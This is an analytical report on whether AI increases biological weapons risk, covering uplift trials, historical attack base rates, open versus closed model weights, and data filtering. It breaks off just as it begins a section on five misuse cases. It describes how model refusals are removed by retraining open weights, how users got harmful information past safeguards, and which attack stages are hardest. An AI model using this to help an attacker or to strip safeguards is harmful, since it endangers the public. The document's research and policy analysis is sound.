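Lack of skill is the best-documented barrier in the history of failed programmes. Living organisms evolve and react to how people handle them, so developers need a long period of trial and error. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* argues that learning to handle pathogens is therefore a greater barrier than obtaining materials. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and rarely write down. Secrecy makes it harder to gather enough of this knowledge in one place. Sandbrink says the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret constrained the Soviet and Iraqi programmes,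 and probably terrorist groups too.

Very few people want mass death, and fewer still would use disease to cause it. Transformer notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. If even one in 1,000 of these graduates went on to attack, this group alone would produce about ten attackers a year.

Of these barriers, AI could most directly affect skill. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to do little for physical dexterity, but thinks they could supply undocumented adjustments to laboratory procedures and combine knowledge from several specialities. If AI systems and laboratory robots took over more of the work, an attacker would also need fewer accomplices. Sandbrink adds that if AI makes the work look easier, more people might try, even if their chance of success stays the same.

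Whether AI could give states more control over a biological weapon's effects is more speculative. Sandbrink suggests that specialised AI design tools could eventually make biological agents more predictable or easier to target, which might make them more attractive to states. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* likewise argues that advances in engineering living things could change how useful states think these weapons are. Cross and Carus reject the idea that technology alone drives states to arm. They point out that influential scientists, rivalries between government departments and fear of enemies have all shaped past decisions, and the history they recount supports this. But they also say that usefulness has probably mattered most, so if AI did make the weapons much more controllable, it would weaken the barrier they consider most important, the weapons' limited usefulness.

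AI has no comparably direct effect on the wish to kill. It also may not make biological weapons more attractive than simpler weapons, since it helps with those too.

### What can we infer from so few attacks?

The record probably understates how often biological attacks have happened more than how large they have been. A poisoned salad bar can look like bad hygiene, and an assassination can look like a heart attack, but tens of thousands of deaths are hard to hide. Even so, a deliberately started epidemic might look natural, so it is not quite certain that no private group or individual has carried out a large attack.

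There is too little data on the largest attacks to tell a low risk from a moderate one. No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic. Righetti estimates the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year without a powerful AI system and 1 per cent a year with one. The chance of seeing none in the past 45 years would be 93 per cent at the lower rate and 64 per cent at the higher one, so the historical record is compatible with both. The four years since ChatGPT's launch are even less informative, because there would be a 96 per cent chance of seeing none even at the higher rate.

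The same problem affects states. If we treat Japan's campaign as one event in about 126 years and assume a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from one event in about 23 years to one in about 5,000 years. The earlier worked example used a rate of one state attack in 500 years, which is inside that range, but so are rates that would reverse the example's conclusions. It also used a figure of a million deaths per attack, far more than most estimates for Japan's entire campaign.

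The record is more informative about small attacks. Outsiders have occasionally carried out crude ones, and the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium considers another crude, small-scale attack likely and a sophisticated one with mass deaths unlikely. But expert help was scarce during the period this record covers, and whether the pattern will last depends on why attacks have been rare.

Two experts gave Second Thoughts very different estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey, of the research organisation RAND, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Montague, who argued that testing is the hardest step in the risk chain, put the number at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory stage is and whether colleagues would notice months of secret work.

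Suppose 8,000 people had been capable of a biological attack for the past 25 years and none had carried one out. That would be 200,000 person-years without an attack. Under a standard statistical rule, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is three divided by the number of person-years, so at most about one capable person in 67,000 would attack in a given year. If only 50 people had been capable, there would be only 1,250 person-years, and the limit would be about one in 400.

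If AI made another million people capable, and they were as willing to attack as those who were capable before, the upper limit would be 15 attacks a year using Sharkey's number and 2,400 using Montague's. The true figures could be far lower, especially as fewer people had the skill 25 years ago. But if Montague is right that hardly anyone is capable today, the absence of attacks is weak evidence that they would remain rare if many people were capable, because hardly anyone has had the choice so far.

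## Whom does AI help most, novices or experts?

Whether AI would enable many more people to attack depends on how much it helps users at each skill level. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, in which some participants have a model and the internet and others have only the internet. Most of the trials below used models without their usual safeguards, so the results approximate what people could do with an open model of the same ability, or what vetted users could do under restricted access. They are a poor guide to public access to closed models, where safeguards would block some of the help.

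### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing this kind of laboratory work. The research non-profit Active Site ran it in Massachusetts between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

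Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff set the goals but gave no technical instruction, so participants had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from an inventory. The tasks resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus.

The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

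| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

So few people finished the core tasks that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result, so Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

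The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a moderate effect. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

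Two smaller pilots do little to narrow the uncertainty. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to put a gene into bacteria and get them to make a small protein. Those with an AI model seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial of basic techniques that the company ran with eight people in 2024, which found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, even without AI, which the company took as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many believe. The Active Site trial only partly supports this, since more people than expected learned to grow cells without AI but far fewer than expected managed the harder tasks.

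### Novices at a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

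Writing a plan for an attack falls somewhere between taking a test and doing practical work. Chan and colleagues cite an early RAND exercise that found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the results. This time, people with the Claude 4 models scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

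The gap between roughly fourfold uplift on a screen and a possible 1.4-fold uplift in the laboratory has several likely causes. Experts usually write the questions in biology tests in technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, then judge whether the answer is right. In the Active Site trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

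Text also conveys some skills badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle a sample or what healthy cells look like. Many people in the AI group made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But those who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so limited use does not fully explain the group's results.

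A third cause is that the tests measure different parts of the risk chain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into stages limited mainly by information and stages limited mainly by materials or practical skill, and finds that most existing tests concentrate on the information stages. A large gain on those tests may therefore leave the hardest step almost unchanged, as in the risk-chain example, where perfect help with five easy steps barely raised the overall chance of success.

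### Trials with trained biologists

OpenAI's early test of GPT-4 included 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Much of the later evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with biologists who had doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence. Each had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work.

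Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The groups were small, and newer models did not consistently lead to fewer failures. Users of the even older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, under slightly different conditions.

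Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field.

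In June 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and a person skilled in using AI, designed a defence for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams finished in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI, so the time saved was not measured.

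Attack planning went less well in a separate exercise with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps and the least on acquisition and production, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 system card, using two specialist and three non-specialist teams. The specialists did slightly better, mainly because they noticed small technical problems that the model had missed, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the non-specialist ones. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

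In the same round of tests, a group of science fellows at Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to try to design a dangerous agent. Raters considered the fellows' plans marginally feasible. Experts in fields such as biodefence and virology also made plans with the model, and judged them largely feasible. The comparison is loose, because the experts rated their own work and neither group was compared with a similar group working without AI. In an outside review of Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urges the company to run larger tests with people and commission independent risk assessments.

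### Why expertise changes the benefit

Tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest why the same model helps some people more than others. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch its mistakes, while others tended to build on them. The mistakes included quantities that were off by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses.

If critical failures occur independently and at random, a plan with an average of m failures has a chance of e^(−m) of containing none. Reducing the average from 6.6 to 4.3, as in the Mythos Preview trial, would then raise the chance of a sound plan from 0.14 per cent to 1.4 per cent for someone who catches no errors. If an expert caught and corrected 80 per cent of the failures (an invented figure), the averages would be 1.32 and 0.86, and the chance of a sound plan would rise from 27 to 42 per cent.

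AI makes the person who catches no errors ten times as likely to succeed, but this is a gain of only 1.2 percentage points. It makes the expert 1.6 times as likely to succeed, a gain of 16 points. AI can therefore help novices most in relative terms and experts most in absolute terms. The expected number of attacks depends on the absolute gain multiplied by the number of people who have it and would use it.

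People with some training may be the most worrying group. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the relevant field mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The crop exercises fit this pattern, since the non-specialists already had doctorates and knew how biologists work, and the model seems to have supplied most of what they lacked. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist and al-Qaeda's microbiologist were in a similar position.

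However, the crop exercises ended with a written plan, so they did not test the practical work at which Aum failed. The Active Site trial did test practical work, but only with novices, and Active Site lists PhD students among the groups that later trials should cover. In a post for METR, which evaluates AI models, Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

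### Are today's models more helpful?

The novices in the Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The results probably understate what a novice could do with a current model.

The models themselves have improved in knowledge and tool use. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology problems, compared with an average of 0.22 for specialists answering questions in their own fields. Experts who had tested earlier models called Mythos 5 the strongest they had evaluated.

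Users have also had more practice, and other companies have had time to build specialised products. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which the models in their trial often got wrong. A model connected to automated laboratory equipment could take over some of the practical work.

The biggest change may be that models now need less guidance. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best results. In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic also had the model write the procedure by itself, with extra software tools. It averaged 4.0 critical failures in five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it. If a model can plan as well without a biologist as with one, a novice can leave the planning to the model.

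This narrows the gap between novices and experts in planning, but it does not teach anyone to handle cells. Not every new model has been more useful to attackers. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer one equal or lower. Anthropic also cautions that AI generally does worse in ordinary use than on well-defined tests, and that users still need scientific knowledge and skill with AI to get a model's best scientific work.

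### Many novices or few experts?

Those who worry most about novices point out that they far outnumber experts. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, there are 133 people with science or engineering degrees for every biologist with a doctorate. If both groups are equally willing to attack, AI adds more successful attacks by the larger group unless it raises each biologist's chance of success by at least 133 times as many percentage points.

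In the calculation about critical failures, the expert's absolute gain was only about 13 times the non-expert's, so on planning alone AI would add about ten times as many successes among the graduates as among the biologists. But the plan must also work in a laboratory, and in the Active Site trial 6.6 per cent of novices completed the core tasks without AI. If 90 per cent of biologists could do so (an invented figure), the expert's gain would be about 174 times the non-expert's, and AI would add slightly more successes among the biologists.

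Adding one difficult step is enough to change the answer from novices to experts, the same pattern Sandberg and Nelson found in their risk chain. The advantage shifts further towards experts if the real work is much harder than the tasks in the trial, but back towards novices if AI comes to help as much with practical tasks as with planning. Differences between the two groups in willingness to attack could also change the result, since few people would spend years on a doctorate in order to kill.

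Timing is another reason to watch experts more closely. People who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer should be able to use a new AI ability before anyone else. By the time novices succeed in a trial, more skilled people would already have been able to exploit similar models for some time. The concern about experts also has a precedent, since the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

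Both novices and experts matter on this evidence, but the more immediate concern is people with laboratory training who lack a particular piece of specialist knowledge, because the latest models are best at supplying it. Mid-2025 models gave novices too little practical help to make many of them dangerous, and biologists using Mythos Preview still could not write a complete procedure.

### What states gain

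States can hire specialists, so a model probably raises their chance of success by a smaller factor than an outsider's. The absolute gain could still be large, because a state has people who can test, correct and produce an improved design. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts, but thought it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances.

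The crop teams did months of work in 16 hours, but if planning takes up a tenth of a weapons programme, even instant planning would shorten the programme by no more than a tenth. Most of the rest is trial and error with living organisms, which can't be rushed.

Small state programmes may therefore gain more than large ones. Most past programmes were small and unsuccessful. If a programme is failing because it lacks one or two specialists, a model that can do their work might make it succeed. The programme would also need to recruit fewer people who might reveal the secret.

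Uplift trials are unlikely to show how large this effect is. A government would not publish a test of its own weapons scientists, and developers have mostly designed their tests around other users. Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into novices, people with some training, expert teams and state programmes. They find that even the highest thresholds set by Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover state programmes. They conclude that the evidence is too limited to set any numerical safety threshold for biology.

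### What this means for access

Open release gives everyone access to the model. It appears to raise each novice's chance of success only slightly, but there are a great many novices. People with laboratory training but no specialist knowledge gain more, and nobody has vetted them. The trials of models without safeguards are a fairly good guide to the effects of open release, except that participants used the best closed models, and open models are usually somewhat less capable.

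Restricted access takes the model away from novices and most people with partial training, but leaves it with states and vetted experts, who gain the most per person in absolute terms. Restriction would therefore reduce the number of potential attackers by much more than it reduces the total uplift. By the inclusion argument, this alone does not make restriction worse than open release, but because of this a trusted access programme does need strong checks, even if it has few members. The staff of biomedical organisations that Anthropic has cleared to use Mythos 5.2, for example, are among the people best able to notice and correct its errors.

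The choice between restricting advanced models and releasing their weights matters most for a trained biologist outside the vetted group. That person could do much of the practical work, and an open model would provide specialist knowledge that they couldn't get from a restricted one.

When the public can use a model but its weights are closed, who benefits most depends on which questions the safeguards block. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. The newer filters on Anthropic's Fable models target advanced biology research, so they should limit help to trained biologists more than help to novices. Novices should still be able to get instructions for growing cells or measuring liquids, because these are part of any biology course and a filter that blocked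 them for novices would also block them for students.

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing access arrangements with a multiplier that is 1 for closed public access, lower when a developer limits access to trusted users, and potentially higher for open weights. For biology, a single multiplier for all users would be misleading, because restricted access might bring it close to zero for novices but leave it almost unchanged for a state that already has the model.

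Because trials are slow, there is reason to treat restricted and open release differently. Four people took more than a year to set up and run the Active Site study, and Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each launch. If a trial shows that a closed model helps attackers more than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards or limit who may use it. Righetti therefore thinks it may be tolerable to release such a model before the results are in, if misuse in the meantime is unlikely. He says this reasoning does not apply to a release that nobody can reverse.

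## What changes when the weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor its use, ban users or recall it, and its refusals are easier to remove. How much this raises the chance of an attack depends on what the model can do that models already available for download can't, and on whether any safeguards built into the weights still work after release.

### What the developer gives up

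A company may be able to tell that a customer is planning an attack from a series of questions over several weeks, even though a single question about growing a virus reveals little. *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that if the same person runs a model on their own computer, usually no one else can find out. In the formula for attack frequency, this raises the chance of not being stopped, even if the open model is no more capable than the closed one.

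Privacy may matter to states too. A secret weapons programme would hesitate to send its questions to a foreign company, so it might prefer a downloaded model to a slightly better one available only through an account. A state with its own model has the same privacy even when access to other models is restricted.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can also give different answers to different people. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces 542 test questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies AI and biological risk. SecureBio thinks some are so dangerous that models should refuse them for everyone, while others, which come from legitimate but exploitable research, should be answered only for verified researchers. Nobody can enforce that second rule on a copy that someone runs privately, so a vaccine laboratory and a stranger get the same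 answers.

Developers of closed models can correct mistakes after launch. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 was crude, because the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, but it worked (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Smaller corrections are routine. Within three months, Google increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of SecureBio's dangerous questions by almost 30 per cent without blocking more harmless ones. Such changes can also weaken protection, and two other closed models began to refuse less over the same period.

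Open release weakens refusals more than any other safeguard. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy can train the model further. Many users would lack the skill to do this, but one skilled person can alter a model and share it with everyone else.

Open models also tend to refuse less in the first place. SecureBio tested 52 models on dangerous questions and found refusal rates from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Closed models had all the highest rates, and no open model refused half the questions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from a later run of the same questions, in which three open models refused more than half, with the highest at 77 per cent, and ten others refused 36 per cent or less. These results compare open release with closed public access. Both tests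 used open models as their developers published them, so the results overstate the protection against someone willing to use an altered copy.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most developers test an open model in the form they plan to publish, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested what an attacker could turn one into. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they retrained a copy so that it almost never refused, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch, which describes a state or a rich organisation better than a lone outsider.

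On one set of written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained copy scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. Testing only the published version would have missed this capability.

The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. Across four tests by SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

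The retrained copy was generally slightly more capable than other open models. On SecureBio's tests, for example, it scored three to five points above the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

OpenAI's researchers did not retrain the other open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. The comparison with o3 also became less reassuring as closed models improved. By the time gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

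### Reflection's trial with novices

Reflection, an American company, published the weights of its first open model, Beam, in November 2026. Beam's safety tests included a trial with 20 people who had no background in science or engineering and no more than an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan relevant to a biological weapon, with no help except the model, and an expert scored the results.

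The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten K3 users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, and without that person the K3 average would have been 1.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial cannot support even that conclusion, because no participants used the internet alone. The many zeros suggest that neither model makes such planning easy for people without scientific training. But the one high score is hard to dismiss, because with one success in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such users who would do well runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

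Beam's lower average may also reflect its refusals. It refused 65 per cent of SecureBio's dangerous questions, while K3 refused at most 36 per cent. The two models scored about the same on practical virology, although K3 was clearly better at advanced biology problems. An altered copy of Beam might therefore have helped the participants more. Reflection reports no biology test of such a copy, so its evidence on the version that would matter most is weaker than OpenAI's.

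### The 2023 dispute

An earlier dispute also centred on the lack of an internet-only group. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues asked participants to pose as attackers and question two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2. The ordinary version mostly refused, but a version that no longer refused gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain a dangerous pathogen. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would make the ability to obtain such pathogens widespread, however carefully developers had safeguarded the models.

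Critics objected that the participants might have found the same information online. *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 critique of the evidence for banning powerful open models, argued that such evidence should show both that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticised an earlier study by Soice and colleagues, in which small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, for also lacking a comparison group.

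The critics were right about the models of the time. RAND and OpenAI soon ran exercises comparing people who used a model with people who had only the internet, and neither found significant uplift. By 2025, better-controlled trials had found that newer models substantially improved people's attack plans and their answers to biology questions, but the Active Site trial found no clear effect on whether novices could do the laboratory work.

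Later evidence supports part of what Gopal and colleagues predicted. More capable models help people plan, and OpenAI's own test confirmed that a determined user can get past a model's refusals. But nobody has shown that open models enable novices to make a pandemic agent.

### When each release justifies the next

OpenAI and Reflection both relied on marginal risk. Reflection's rule is that a release must not add risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem". That rule is reasonable for a single release.

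But every release also adds to the open models that the next one is compared with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) then used gpt-oss as one of three baselines and found that Meta's new model added no meaningful risk. Reflection compared Beam with 12 open models, among them gpt-oss and the much newer K3. Each company may have been right about its own release, but none of these comparisons shows that the growing collection of open models is safe.

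Small increases are also easy to miss. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their tests have margins of error several points wide. If five successive models each scored three points higher than the last, every developer might reasonably report no clear difference, although the fifth model would score 15 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

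The least cautious developer has the most influence on the baseline, because once one company publishes a capable model that refuses very little, every later developer can pass the test by being no worse. Meta also left out the kind of retraining that OpenAI did, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is doubtful if users can download a model that an expert has already altered.

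Test scores do not measure everything that makes a model useful to an attacker. If a model scores no higher than its rivals but costs less to run, more people can use it privately and without monitoring. Reflection says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many comparable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier.

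One remedy would be to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet alone or the open models available on a particular date, and set a limit that no open model may exceed. OpenAI's High threshold is a limit of this kind. The drawback is that a company might have to withhold a model that adds no danger beyond that of models other companies have already released. A fixed limit would also reduce risk only if most leading developers followed it.

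### How far behind are open models?

If every company that trains leading models kept its weights private, outsiders would have only today's open models. As long as some companies publish their weights, restriction only delays access, by as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

The latest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, he finds the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high on a general index of ability. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

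Three other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the average lag since January 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, an organisation that favours open models, measures the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| What was compared | Lag of open models | Source |
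|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
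| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The longer lag on secret tests may mean that open models do better on questions that resemble their training data. If so, general indexes overstate their abilities. The gap shows no clear sign of closing. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

The evidence for biology is thin. SecureBio puts closed models' lead at around four months, but this seems to be the general figure and not a separate measurement for biology. One rough check comes from the gpt-oss study, in which the retrained copy was about level with o3 on SecureBio's biology tests less than four months after o3's launch. More recently, the best open model in Reflection's comparison answered 56 per cent of SecureBio's text-only virology questions correctly, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on practical virology problems in June 2026.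 The two sets of questions may differ, but the scores suggest that the lag in this kind of knowledge is short. They don't measure how well the models would help someone through months of laboratory work.

### What a few months buys

The value of a lag between closed and open models depends on how fast the danger is growing. Suppose AI's contribution to attack frequency would double every year if the best models were open from launch. If safeguards stopped all misuse of closed models, a lag of L years would reduce that contribution at any given time to 2^(−L) of what it would otherwise be. A three-month lag would prevent 16 per cent of AI-assisted attacks, a four-month lag 21 per cent and a ten-month lag 44 per cent. The doubling time is invented, and with slower growth each month of lag would prevent a smaller share of attacks.

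A lag also gives warning, because the abilities of today's best closed models show roughly what anyone will be able to download in a few months. That is long enough to update the software that checks DNA orders, or to alert laboratories to a new kind of misuse, but too short to develop and manufacture a vaccine. It is also too short for an uplift trial on the scale of Active Site's. By the time such a trial found a closed model dangerous, people could probably download an equally capable one.

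Restricted access would give defenders more warning than these estimates suggest, because they start when a closed model goes on public sale. Anthropic gave selected organisations its first Mythos model about two months before it sold a model of the same class to everyone. If an open model took another three or four months to catch up, those organisations would have had five or six months to prepare. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same level earlier with private models.

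A rule that applied only to American companies would barely affect the delay. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The best open model is Chinese, so removing every American open model would have left the overall lag in December at three months.

### Leaving dangerous biology out

Because refusals are easy to remove, researchers have looked for more durable safeguards in the weights themselves. The most promising is data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the training data before training starts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training. If a model was never trained on certain facts, removing its refusals won't reveal them.

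In the main experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, the filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about such material, but their general abilities were intact. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required. The researchers then retrained the filtered models on 300 million tokens (roughly 200 million words) of the missing kind of material, and these models still scored well below unfiltered ones.

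*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and says that undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. The study extends the method to specialised biology tools, where removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks. The effect was stronger in larger models. *DETER* (2026) also cites work in which a more precise form of filtering became more effective as models grew. These findings about size matter because the *Deep Ignorance* models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and nobody has published a comparable test on an open model as large as Kimi K3.

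Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several sets of biology data by about half before training gpt-oss. It then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is probably because the remaining half still contained most of the same facts.

Even a strictly filtered model can still use dangerous information that it receives from outside, and no defence in the *Deep Ignorance* study withstood every attack the researchers tried. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could help people remove safeguards from open biology tools. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder, not impossible. A state with its own biologists and data could put the missing knowledge back, but most outsiders, the group that gains the most new access from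 open release, could not.

Filtering takes the same knowledge away from vaccine researchers. A developer could reduce this harm by publishing a filtered model and offering an unfiltered one through a trusted access programme. The public could then run and modify the filtered model, and only the most dangerous biological knowledge would remain restricted.

Filtering would not reduce risk much unless the makers of the strongest open models adopted it, and Beam shows that this is not yet standard practice. Reflection filtered Beam's training data for personal information and sexual content, and says future models will have filters aimed at particular harms. On SecureBio's test of practical work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of the 13 open models Reflection compared. The reference score for human experts was 31 per cent.

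## Does closed access keep models in trustworthy hands?

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose its customers, but people it has turned away may still get access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists, several with state support, used Claude for potentially dangerous biology from places where the company does not offer it. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. As far as Anthropic knew, no other company had published evidence that people might be misusing its models to develop biological weapons.

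The scientists used Claude models on sale to the public, so the cases are evidence about public access to closed models. None involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

### The five cases

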